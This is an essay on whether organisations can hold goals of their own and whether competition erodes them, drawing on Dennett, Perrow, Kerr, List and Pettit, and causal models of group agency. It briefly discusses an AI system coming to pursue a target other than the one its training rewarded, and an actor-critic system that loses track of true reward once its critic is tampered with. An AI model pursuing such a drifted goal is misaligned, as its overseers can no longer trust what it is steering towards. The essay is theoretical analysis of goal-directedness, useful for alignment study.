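# Can organisations have goals of their own, and do those goals survive market competition?

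## What does it mean to say that an organisation wants something?

People say that a company wants a bigger share of the market, or that a charity wants to end malaria. But an organisation consists of many people, most of whom want other things, such as a salary or an interesting job. Philosophers, economists and organisation theorists disagree about what such statements mean, and about whether an organisation that must compete for customers, capital and staff can keep any purpose besides profit. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ask these questions because an AI agent, a program that pursues a task with little supervision, may also consist of many parts that make their own decisions. Pressures that its designers did not choose may also shape what it pursues, much as competition may shape what a firm pursues.

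A hypothetical company makes household water filters. Its founders set it up because they sincerely wanted to supply safe water, and the company tests every filter before it leaves the factory. Buyers see the price and the box, but not the test or what it costs, and a filter that would fail looks exactly like one that would pass. Rival companies do not test their filters, so this company bears a cost that they avoid, and it cannot easily charge anyone for the testing.

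### Three readings of "want"

Suppose someone says that the filter-maker wants people to have safe water. On a behavioural reading, this means that the company reliably steers towards safe water, so it still produces safe filters when a test bench breaks or a supplier sends bad carbon. On a representational reading, something inside the company stands for safe water and guides its decisions, perhaps a contamination limit that the production manager has to meet before anything ships. On a felt reading, the company experiences a desire, as a thirsty person does.

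These can occur separately. A company could steer towards an outcome that nobody mentions in its documents or meetings. A contamination limit could govern every shipment and the water could still be unsafe, because the limit covers the wrong contaminant.

Different arguments depend on different readings. Economists who dispute whether competition removes firms that do not maximise profit need only the behavioural reading, since customers and lenders respond to what a firm does. The claim that a firm can drop a principle its leaders still hold requires the representational reading as well, because the claim is about a difference between what guides the firm's decisions and what its leaders believe. So does the theory of group agency, which holds that an organised group itself forms beliefs and aims and acts on them. Only the felt reading requires consciousness. It is relevant to whether a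 company can suffer, but not to whether it survives in a market.

Some of the old disagreement in management research seems to come from people meaning different things by a firm's goal. *Organizational goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018), a review of that research, recounts how classical economics treated the firm as a single actor with a single goal, maximum profit. Richard Cyert and James March objected in 1963 that only individual people, not groups, have goals. If this means that groups don't feel desire, it is hard to dispute. But Cyert and March went on to describe the firm as a coalition of shareholders, managers, employees and others, who bargain until they settle on goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. If that bargaining produces a sales goal that then determines how much the factory makes, the firm has a goal in the representational sense,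 whoever first proposed it.

### Predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) gave the behavioural reading its best-known defence in *True Believers*, which describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. This is far easier for an alarm clock, because a glance at the dial is enough, whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. For a person or a chess program, even the design stance may be impractical, which leaves the intentional stance. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

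Dennett's working rule for attributing beliefs is to credit a system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. A rival's sales director could apply this rule to the filter-maker without noticing. She assumes that the company knows whatever it could have learned from its sales figures and returned filters, and that it wants to stay in business and keep its filters safe. Without needing to know who sits on its board, she predicts that it will respond to a price cut by using cheaper packaging before it reduces testing.

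Dennett himself raises the objection that the stance works on anything. If we credit the lectern in his lecture room with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. He answers that this is no reason to ascribe beliefs to the lectern, because we could already predict that it would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and some machines, the stance lets us make predictions that no other practical method can.

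In his earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it, which makes wanting sound like a fact about the observer. By 1981 he was discouraging that reading. He argued that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective matter. He imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee each motion of his fingers on the telephone. But they miss something real if they don't see that countless other finger motions, or even another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

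That point applies rather well to organisations, although Dennett is not discussing them there. If the filter-maker replaces its whole purchasing department and still buys the same test equipment, the company's behaviour has a pattern that a list of who did what each day would not reveal.

Dennett treats the behavioural and representational readings as separate empirical claims. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he regards as beyond serious doubt for people. The second is that a matching pattern inside the system produces the behaviour, with a distinct internal state for each belief. He thinks some version of this second claim will prove true of human brains, but mainly because nobody has come up with a detailed alternative. He does not require anyone to find the inner states before using the stance. Once the stance works on an object, one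 tries to interpret some of its internal states as representations, and a state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating behaviour.

By that standard a thermostat already has a representation of the room, but a very thin one, because the same device could be rewired to control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The more ways a system has of learning about its surroundings and acting on them, the fewer other things it could be rewired to control. A contamination limit that managers consult when they buy carbon, train staff and decide what to ship would do well on this test, but the same limit would not if it appeared only in a brochure.

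Dennett says that when a person holds contradictory beliefs or deceives himself, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what he believes and desires. This probably matters more for companies than for people, because organisations contradict themselves fairly often. For example, one department may cut the cost of a product while another advertises its quality. So the question of what a company "really" wants will sometimes have no answer, even with more evidence.

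### The blender and the apples

Dennett asks whether ascribing a desire to a system helps to predict what it does. In a later post about AI, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from a wide range of starting points and despite a wide variety of obstacles. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if a blender full of oranges spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals. They could do so without any view about how it works, and Soares does not claim that such a system feels anything.

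The lectern fails here as well. Carry it out into the corridor and it stays in the corridor.

Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves is steering the board towards checkmate, so it has a small degree of wanting, but only within the game. Soares's main thesis is that success at long, difficult tasks goes together with this kind of wanting, because events keep disrupting plans, and a system that picked a new target after each disruption would seldom hit the original one. Critics of the post dispute how strong that link is, partly by pointing to corporations, but the definition is useful whether or not the thesis holds.

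Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its training rewarded. His example is human evolution. An observer of early humans might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had wanted food, warmth, admiration and other things that used to accompany having descendants. Companies raise the same problem. While safe filters sell well, a company that seeks safety behaves almost identically to one that seeks sales, so an outsider who watches only during those years cannot tell which it is.

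### What the charter states and what the decisions serve

Sociologists of organisations had faced a version of this problem decades earlier. In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations*, Charles Perrow (1961) argued that to understand an organisation, one must examine the goals "reflected in operating policies", which he called operative goals. He contrasted these with official goals, the general aims in an organisation's charter, annual reports and public statements. Perrow describes official goals as "purposely vague and general" (quoted in Kerr, 1995, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*). They don't specify which of several ways to pursue an aim, or which goal takes priority when two conflict.

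Perrow's main illustration was the voluntary general hospital. He proposed that an organisation's technology and stage of growth determine which task is most pressing: raising capital, winning acceptance, assembling skills or coordinating the work. Whoever handles that task tends to gain power, and the powerful group sets the limits of the operative goals. If that is right, a hospital's operative goals could change over the decades while its charter stayed the same.

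Here, an organisation's official aim means the purpose it states in its charter, mission statement or public pledges. Its operative aim means the purpose its decisions serve, whether or not it states that purpose. The two can coincide, as they do at first for the filter-maker, whose charter promises safe water and whose managers pay for the tests.

An organisation's stated goal can differ from the goal its behaviour serves without anyone lying. In an article first published in 1975, the management scholar Kerr describes the claims division of a large American insurer that wanted accurate payments. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders protested when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new staff soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Pay rises did little to correct this. Outstanding workers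 got 5 per cent, nearly everyone else got 4, and even gross negligence still brought 3. But three absences or late arrivals within six months cost a worker the whole 4 or 5 per cent. The firm got attendance because it rewarded attendance, although it had hoped for performance.

By Soares's definition, the division was aiming to avoid complaints, and the overpayments were a side effect. If policyholders had begun to send angry letters about overpayments, the clerks would presumably have stopped overpaying. One therefore has to infer an operative aim from what the decisions hold constant when circumstances change, because the results alone are not enough. Kerr's cases are illustrations rather than a sample, so they cannot show how common such gaps are. He also allows for hypocrisy, since the people who set the rewards are sometimes getting exactly the behaviour they want, whatever they say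 in public.

### Firms and non-profits

A firm, in the economic sense, is an organisation that sells goods or services and has owners. The owners control it, directly or through managers, and have a right to whatever is left after it has paid its bills. To explain why firms exist when individuals could simply trade with each other, Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, bureaucracies and clans*, reports the answer that Ronald Coase proposed in 1937 and Oliver Williamson later developed: under some conditions an organisation can handle dealings between its members more cheaply than a market could, even after paying for managers and accountants. This explanation does not require the members to share a purpose. Ouchi doubts that they usually do, and cites Herbert Simon's suspicion that people within an organisation rarely have a common understanding of its goals.

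A non-profit has no owners in this sense. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) use the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's definition, under which a non-profit may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. Economists call this rule the non-distribution constraint. *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* (Fisman and Hubbard, 2003) identifies it as the assumption that connects the various theories of non-profits.

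Despite the name, a non-profit may make a profit and spend it on its mission, as Learning to Give's *Non-Distribution Constraint* points out. The rule also allows reasonable pay for work done. If the filter-maker were a non-profit, it could sell filters for more than they cost and use the surplus to buy a second test bench, but it could not distribute the surplus to its founders.

The constraint removes one reason for skipping the tests, since nobody in charge could take the savings as a dividend. But it does not by itself make safe water the organisation's actual aim, because the managers of a non-profit might still care most about its size or about having an easy life. The rivals would also still have lower costs.

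### Selection and adaptation

Those lower costs could affect the industry through market selection or adaptation. In market selection, some firms grow and others shrink or close, depending on their financial results. In adaptation, a single organisation changes as it learns, imitates others or responds to incentives. *Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) describes six debates that divided the field. One is whether organisational forms change through "internal adaptation" or "environmental selection". Another is how much choice managers have if outside constraints largely determine what happens to their organisation.

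Some invented numbers show the difference between selection and adaptation. The filter-maker starts with half the market and tests every filter it makes, while its rivals test none, so half of all filters sold have passed a test. Some years later, only one in ten has. This could be the result of selection, if the company still tests every filter but cheaper rivals have reduced its share of the market to a tenth. It could also be the result of adaptation, if the company still has half the market but has copied its rivals and now tests only one filter in five.

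Selection and adaptation can produce the same decline in the industry total, but they have nearly opposite implications for whether an organisation can keep its purpose. Under selection, the filter-maker kept its operative aim but lost its customers. If it had adapted instead, it would have kept them by changing that aim, though its founders might still sincerely tell them that it exists to supply safe water. The two processes can also reinforce each other, since managers who have watched a careful competitor go out of business have a reason to cut tests before the same thing happens to them.

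## Can a group be an agent with aims of its own?

Competition can have changed the filter-maker's aim only if the company had an aim, and not just directors and employees who each had their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend group-agent realism, the view that some organised groups have beliefs and desires that do not reduce to those of their members. Their opponents accept that people in companies make decisions together, often very effectively, but deny that this makes the company an agent in addition to its members.

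### What a group must be able to do

List and Pettit use a functional standard, judging a system by what it does, whatever it is made of. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on those goals in ways that fit its representations. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a robot whose only goal is to stand fallen objects upright on a table. It scans for a glass or bottle on its side and adjusts its movements to the object's size, shape and distance. It may misjudge a position in odd lighting or knock something off the edge and still be an agent, because Pettit requires reliability only in normal circumstances. A sunflower turns to face the sun, but it doesn't qualify as an agent because it copes with too little variation.

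Many groups that act together fail this test too. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and achieve it. But nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what those particular people would have thought of. A company, a church or a club has what Pettit calls "a plan for making plans". If the filter-maker's carbon supplier fails, the company's procedures determine who looks for another one, who may approve the price and who checks the quality, and they would do so even if different people held those jobs.

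Bees and ants also form colonies that pursue goals flexibly, but they do so more or less mechanically. Pettit thinks people can form a group agent only if they knowingly go along with what the group requires of them. This is a weak condition. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starving satisfies it, and so does someone who does not care about the company's purpose.

Peter French had made a related argument in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He wrote that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules that settle which decisions count as the corporation's own. Suppose the filter-maker's board votes to buy a second test bench. One director wants safe water, another owes the seller a favour, and the third wants to end the meeting. If the vote followed the rules and the purchase carries out the company's policy of testing every filter,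 then on French's account the company bought the bench in order to test filters, even though only one director had that reason.

I find this convincing as far as it goes.

It shows that a company's reason for acting can differ from the reasons of most of the people who voted. But an organisation chart and a rulebook could produce decisions that contradict each other, and a system whose decisions keep doing so is a poor candidate for an agent. List and Pettit's main contribution concerns this problem.

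### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three directors must decide whether the filter-maker will launch a new filter. All three agree that the company should launch the filter only if it is both safe and profitable.

| Director | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, their majority votes contradict one another. Majorities accept that the filter is safe, that it is profitable, and that a safe and profitable filter should go on sale, but a majority rejects the launch. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1993, in which most judges find that a contract existed and most find that the defendant broke it, but most find the defendant not liable.

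Inconsistent majorities do not always matter. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) imagines a television station that asks three viewers about replacing one of two programmes with Olympic diving. Two want the diving to replace one of the programmes, but two want to keep the first and two want to keep the second. No viewer's own answers conflict, because a different pair makes up each majority. The viewers simply disagree, and the station has a scheduling problem. The directors, however, have to act together on their answers. They cannot both launch the filter and withhold it, and they may have to give a lender or a regulator a reason for their choice.

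### Why better voting rules do not remove the problem

One might hope that some cleverer rule than majority voting would always turn the directors' views into a consistent set. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule can do this while meeting four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of views that individually consistent directors might hold.
- Anonymity: the directors count equally, so the result stays the same if two of them swap views.
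- Systematicity: the board's view on a proposition depends only on the directors' views on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: for every proposition on the agenda the board accepts either it or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever on the agenda follows from what it has accepted.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two independent propositions, their conjunction and the negations of all three. The example of the three directors shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, and that the same numbers suffice for every proposition. If two supporters out of three are enough, the board must accept that the filter is safe, that it is profitable and that it should not go on sale, which is inconsistent. If two are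 not enough, the board cannot accept that the filter is safe, so it must accept that it is unsafe. Only one director holds that view, so one supporter must be enough. But the launch also has one supporter, so the board must accept launching a filter that it has judged unsafe, which is also inconsistent.

A real board therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It could give up equality and let the chair decide everything, but then its views are just the chair's. It could accept only what all three directors accept, which keeps it consistent but leaves it with no view on safety, profit or the launch. Universal domain matters less if the directors' opinions happen not to produce the conflict, but nobody can count on that.

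The most interesting option is to give up systematicity. The directors could vote only on safety and profitability and derive the launch decision from the results. The filter would then go on sale even though two of the three directors oppose the launch. Pettit prefers a more flexible version, the straw-vote procedure, in which the group votes on each question in turn and checks each result against what it has already accepted. When the vote against the launch conflicts with the earlier votes, the directors discuss which of the three results to reverse. They might approve the launch, decide that the filter is unsafe, or decide that it will lose money. Whichever they choose, they overrule a majority on at least one question, because the three majority views are jointly inconsistent.

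A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose the directors add a third requirement, that the factory can make enough filters. A doubts only the factory's capacity, B only the profit, and C only the safety. Each requirement gets two votes out of three, so a board that reasons from its votes on the requirements launches the filter, although all three directors think it should not.

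This refutes one simple theory of group attitudes. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who wrote in 1975 that ascribing a mental state to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. List agrees that this is right for opinion polls. Nobody expects a sample of teenagers to act on its majority views, and it is not a problem if those views are inconsistent. But the theory misdescribes the board, whose view about the launch does not follow from its members' views about the launch.

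The result is also more modest than the phrase "a mind of its own" might suggest. The directors' views on every question, together with the procedure they follow, fully explain the board's position. List makes the same point in *Group agency and social ontology*, where he describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations.

### When a board has no stable want

A similar problem arises when the directors disagree about aims rather than facts. Suppose the filter-maker can test every filter, test a sample, or test none. Director A cares mostly about cost. B thinks testing a sample is a sensible compromise. C wants every filter tested, but thinks testing a sample gives false assurance and would be worse than testing none.

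| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Test none | Test a sample | Test all |
| B | Test a sample | Test all | Test none |
| C | Test all | Test none | Test a sample |

Directors A and B prefer testing a sample to testing all. A and C prefer testing none to testing a sample. B and C prefer testing all to testing none. So the majority preferences form a cycle, even though each director has a clear ranking.

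If the company tests every filter today, a motion to test only a sample passes by two votes to one. At the next meeting, a motion to stop testing passes by the same margin, and at the one after that, so does a motion to test every filter. The company has changed its policy three times and returned to the original one, although nobody has changed their mind. If the board instead votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, all in one meeting, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever writes the agenda chooses the policy.

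By the behavioural standard, such a board wants neither tested filters nor untested ones. Its decision depends on the order in which it considers the options, and a system with a real aim would compensate for that kind of accident. This problem is closely related to the discursive dilemma. If we treat rankings such as "testing all is better than testing none" as propositions, and add the requirement that preferences not run in a circle, the directors' majorities accept an inconsistent set of propositions.

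The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this difficulty is general. Suppose a group has three or more options, and a rule always turns its members' individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, follows any unanimous preference, and ranks each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair. Arrow proved that such a rule must make one member a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others think.

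But a cycle arises only under a particular pattern of disagreement. If C preferred sample testing to no testing, the three options would lie on a single scale from less testing to more, and each director would like an option less the further it lay from their favourite. Testing a sample would then beat both alternatives whatever the order of votes, so the company would have a stable preference. A board can also escape a cycle by adopting a policy that overrides the vote, such as a charter that requires it to test every filter. The political scientist William Riker argued, and List repeats, that in elections there is no "will of the people" apart from the procedure that generates it. A company's aim likewise depends on its procedures as well as its people, so it may acquire a different aim if it changes its procedures.

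None of this shows that the problems are common. If three directors formed their opinions at random, they would meet the discursive dilemma in 6 of 64 possible combinations of views about safety and profit, and a cycle in 12 of 216 possible combinations of rankings. Real directors talk and often share a background, which probably makes conflicts rarer, although coalition-building could make them more frequent. The realist argument requires only that conflicts be possible, because a group that reliably stays consistent must have some way of dealing with them when they occur.

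### Could individuals in roles explain everything?

In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Kirk Ludwig argues that the only agents in a company are individuals. He agrees that a company's behaviour can stay the same while its staff change, and that this tempts people to credit the company with beliefs and goals. His account of such talk, which he calls deflationary, relies on status roles. People collectively accept that whoever occupies a certain position has a certain function, and the occupant performs that function partly through her own intentional actions. A finance director's signature commits the company to a loan because the people involved accept that it does, much as they accept that a piece of paper is money. For Ludwig, saying that the company borrowed the money is a convenient way to describe what these individuals did.

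The discursive dilemma does not refute Ludwig's account. He can say that each director has a view on whether the launch is a mistake, and that each also intends to act on whatever the agreed procedure produces. These intentions and the procedure fully explain the launch. He can also say that the company keeps testing filters after its purchasing staff leave because new people take over their roles. So List and Pettit's theorem defeats Quinton's account, on which a group's attitude summarises its members' attitudes on the same question, but not Ludwig's, which allows individuals to have attitudes about roles and procedures.

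This leaves the realist with Dennett's point about the Martians, that someone who follows only the individuals could miss a real pattern in what the company does. That is a good reason to describe a company in terms of aims, but Ludwig can accept the description and still deny that the company is an agent in addition to its members.

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) rejects the views that group agency is a metaphor, that the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals, and that theories of society can do without group agents. The discursive dilemma is a good answer to anyone who takes the metaphor to summarise what most members think. Pettit also has an answer to anyone who locates the agency in a leader, except where the leader decides everything. He concedes in *Five elements of group agency* that one might describe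 such a group as a single powerful person whom others obey. Most organisations instead have to construct their position from conflicting votes, and it may be a position that no single person holds.

The third kind of doubt is harder to answer, because it depends on whether talk of group agents improves predictions. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, examines whether group agency is just a fiction, and argues in a further paper that List and Pettit underestimate strategic behaviour among members. Suppose, for example, that the directors vote separately on safety and profitability, and those results decide whether the filter is launched. B thinks the filter is safe but opposes the launch because it will lose money. If B votes honestly, the filter goes on sale. If B falsely votes that it is unsafe, safety loses by two votes to one and the launch fails. C could also block the launch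 by falsely voting that the filter will not make a profit. Either lie produces the same result as a direct vote on the launch, so the board loses its supposed independence from its majority.

An observer who treats this board as a rational agent with sincere beliefs about safety would mispredict its behaviour, and would do better to study what each director stands to gain. This objection is serious where members care a great deal about particular decisions and can hide their reasons, but weaker where they have to defend their votes to colleagues or care whether the stated reasons are true. A director who falsely declares a filter unsafe, for example, may have to explain herself when the company sells the same design abroad. Whether the group-level description predicts better therefore seems to vary between organisations, and neither side can settle the question by analysing the concept of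 an agent.

### The argument from disagreement about desires

Moen's objection concerns prediction. *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023), an article in the journal *Inquiry*, makes a more metaphysical case, based on the difference between beliefs and desires. A belief succeeds when it matches the world, whereas a desire succeeds when the world comes to match it. The article argues that the best explanation of how the two behave is that beliefs only represent and desires only motivate. Some philosophers think instead that a single basic mental state can do both, for example because wanting a drink partly consists in representing it as something one has reason to have. But someone can want to smoke while believing that she has no reason at all to smoke, and if her desire also represented her reasons, she would be contradicting herself. Desires also tend to persist against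 the evidence and to encourage wishful thinking, as when a heavy drinker looks for proof that wine is healthy.

The article next argues that if a fire brigade has mental states, a desire to put out fires ought to be one of them. But an alarm both informs the brigade and immediately sets it in motion, and a brigade that received alarms without becoming motivated would hardly be a fire brigade. The article concludes that the brigade's desire would have to both represent and motivate. If no basic mental state does both, the realist has credited the brigade with a kind of state that does not exist, so corporations have no mental states of their own.

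The weak point is the claim about the fire brigade. A simpler explanation is that the brigade has a standing desire to put out fires, and the alarm gives it a belief about where one is. The article objects that this belief and desire could fail to connect in a wide range of possible situations, which would leave a gap in the motivation of a body whose central aim is to fight fires. But an individual firefighter might also hear the alarm on a day when she is too exhausted or depressed to care, and we wouldn't infer that she had never had an ordinary desire to put out fires. Pettit's standard requires only that an agent act reliably on its goals in normal circumstances. Perhaps we would stop calling an organisation a fire brigade if it ignored every alarm, but that is a fact about how we use the words "fire brigade", not about how the organisation's internal states are arranged.

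The article also defers the question of how corporations work if they have no mental states. Even if its conclusion were right, it would apply to wanting in the representational sense. A brigade that puts out fires under many different conditions would still want to do so in the behavioural sense.

### Individualism and interpretation

Carol Rovane objects to List and Pettit from the opposite direction. In *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014) she argues that they cannot combine realism about groups with the assumption that human beings are the natural, ready-made agents out of which groups are built. In her view, an agent is something committed to thinking and acting as a rational unity. Human biology does not guarantee this unity, and people achieve it through effort. A group of people may achieve it, and so may a part of one person's life that she keeps separate from the rest. When people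 do reason as a group, they reason from the group's point of view and do not each keep a complete rival one alongside it.

Rovane seems right that a functional standard should not favour agents with a single body. If consistency and flexible pursuit of goals make the board an agent, a director who has not reconciled her own opinions should not automatically count as a better one. Rovane's account fits a close research team or a long partnership rather well. It fits an ordinary company less well, because directors usually keep their own opinions about what the board decides and can resign. Her argument is also a reason to be careful about where we look for an agent, since the claims division of Kerr's insurer, which avoided complaints quite consistently, may have been a more unified agent than the firm as a whole.

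Townsend questions instead how a group could become an agent in the first place. Pettit says members who meet the discursive dilemma respond by arranging to reason as a group. But if the group has to make that response, it must already be an agent. Pettit can avoid part of the problem by starting with a joint intention. Each person intends that they promote some purpose together and intends to play a part, because they believe the others intend the same, and all of this is common knowledge. That explains why separate individuals would care about consistency, but Townsend doubts that it explains how they produce a collective response. He tentatively suggests that a group's standing as an agent depends partly on how outsiders treat it.

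For companies, the difficulty seems manageable. Founders can sign articles of association as individuals, so no group agent has to exist beforehand. The law then requires everyone else to treat the company as a single party to contracts. But this answer makes outsiders part of the explanation, as Townsend proposed.

Deborah Tollefsen relies even more on interpretation. On the interpretivist view in her *Groups as Agents* (2015), an organisation has beliefs and desires if we can make good sense of its behaviour by taking the intentional stance towards it. She does not require a separate inner state for each belief. Her view therefore avoids having to find where a company's desires are located, and it explains why organisations with very different structures can all have beliefs and desires. But it depends on the interpretations succeeding, so Moen's argument about strategic voting threatens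 it directly. If watching the individual directors is practical and yields better predictions, there is less reason to treat the board as a believer. Tollefsen's view is stronger for a company with thousands of employees, whose private calculations no outsider could track.

### What the dispute changes in practice

The dispute has very little bearing on whether a company can survive while it tests every filter. Ludwig and Pettit would agree about how many filters the company tests, what the tests cost and how customers respond, and that the company's procedures affect what it does. Only Quinton's view would badly mislead an investigator, because it implies that surveying the staff would reveal what the company wants.

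Suppose the board votes on safety and profitability, launches the filter, and the filter proves unsafe. Only A favoured the launch. But B had also voted that the filter was safe, and C, who had doubted its safety, helped bring about the launch by voting that it would be profitable. Blaming directors according to their opinion of the launch would single out A and miss B's mistake. A realist can hold the company responsible as well as the directors, and can ask it to change the procedure that turned their votes into a launch. Moen does not rule this out, since he allows that it may be right to hold certain groups responsible even if calling them agents does not help predict what they do.

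The dispute also affects how much weight to give a company's promises. Pettit argues that an authorised spokesperson who announces a group's intention creates that intention rather than reporting one that already existed, because the members have accepted that they will act on what she says. The group therefore cannot excuse a broken promise by saying that it was mistaken about its own mind. Her statement has this effect only while the members do act on it. The insurer's head office could have made weekly announcements of a policy of accurate payment without changing what the clerks in the claims division did. Accurate payment would then have been an official aim but not an operative one.

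On Pettit's account, a group can go further and pledge an intention, which also gives up the excuse of having changed its mind. It can do this because it expects to benefit from being trusted, including from showing that it keeps its word. A pledge to test every filter is therefore most credible when customers or lenders can find out whether the company has kept it, but the filter-maker's customers have no way to find out.

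## How can we test whether an organisation has a goal?

An observer who watched every test at the filter-maker's factory would still have to work out what the tests were for. The company's record fits equally well with the hypotheses that it wants people to have safe water, that it wants to avoid lawsuits, and that it wants to do exactly what it has done since it opened.

### Goals that fit everything

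The triviality problem is that a hypothesis of that last kind is always available. Economists represent a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. For any series of decisions, we can give that series the value 1 and every other series 0, and whoever made the decisions has then pursued the goal perfectly. A constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number, is even less demanding. It makes every choice a best choice, so the filter-maker, Dennett's lectern and a landslide all count as ideally rational. As Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, this goal never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no prediction with any content.

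In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score for how strongly a system's decisions suggest that it is pursuing a given goal. They model agents that pursue the goal at every level of competence but otherwise behave as randomly as possible. The score is how much better than chance the best of these models predicts the system's actual decisions.

Suppose the filter-maker regularly chooses between a safe batch of carbon and a cheaper one that may be unsafe, and picks the safe batch nine times in ten. The best-fitting model of a safety-seeker gives the safe batch a probability of 0.9. It predicts the choices better than a coin toss by an average of 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per decision. Perfect prediction would score 1. A constant utility function favours neither batch, so its model is equivalent to a coin toss and scores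 0.

A company that picked the doubtful batch nine times in ten would also score 0.53 for "wants safe carbon", because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, in either direction. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue for a negative score in that case. A bigger problem for our purposes is that the same batch may serve two goals. If safe carbon also means fewer refunds, "wants profit" scores 0.53 as well. To tell the two goals apart, we need to know what the company would do when they require different choices.

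### One agent in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues base their test on such changes of circumstance. They ask when a model with a single agent can replace a model of a group's members without leading to wrong answers. Their test considers only behaviour, so the members don't need to share plans or even know about each other.

The test starts with a detailed model of the members, which includes what each of them decides, what each wants, and how each would adjust if the others or the surroundings changed. Next comes a simple model with one decision-maker in the group's place, and a dictionary that translates facts and changes from the detailed model into the simple one. Now make some change, called an intervention. One can work out how the members respond and then translate the result, or translate the change first and work out how the single agent responds. The two routes have to agree:

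P(translated result, after the change in the detailed model) = P(result, after the translated change in the simple model)

This must hold for every change that the dictionary covers, including no change. The single decision-maker must also respond rationally to some utility function. A non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two situations.

If the filter-maker's carbon supplier doubles its price, the detailed model simulates how the purchasing manager, the finance director and the production manager react to the news and to each other. In the simple model, the company is a single agent that wants safe water and has to pay its bills. If both models predict the same number of tested filters, the simple model has passed one of the many comparisons we need to make.

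Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if each member keeps to a fixed rule, however the consequences of following it change. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. An example would be an office where nobody may depart from the manual, even after its instructions have stopped working.

Their main example of a group that passes comes from machine learning. An actor-critic system learns using two parts. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world, and that state affects a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's is to get a high prediction, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

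The simplest version has two actions and two states. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. An accurate critic predicts r₀(1 − s₀) + r₁s₀ for action 0 and r₀(1 − s₁) + r₁s₁ for action 1. These are the true expected rewards, so an actor that follows the higher prediction maximises expected reward. With s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.7, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.9, the predictions are 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor takes action 1. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor takes action 0. A model with a single agent whose goal is reward, and no critic, predicts the same actions for these and any other values.

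This solves a small puzzle. A standard method for inferring incentives from a causal diagram implied that neither the actor nor the critic had any incentive to influence the state, although the system as a whole clearly steers it. In 2023, Kenton and colleagues suggested treating the actor and critic as one agent, but they gave no argument for it.

The equivalence is limited because the dictionary covers changes to the world and the rewards but not tampering with the critic. If we freeze the critic's predictions at 0.26 and 0.66 and swap the rewards, the actor still takes action 1, which is now worse. A company might similarly pair an analyst whose bonus depends on accurate sales forecasts with a manager who launches whichever product has the highest forecast. Together they pursue sales as long as the analyst keeps the forecasts up to date.

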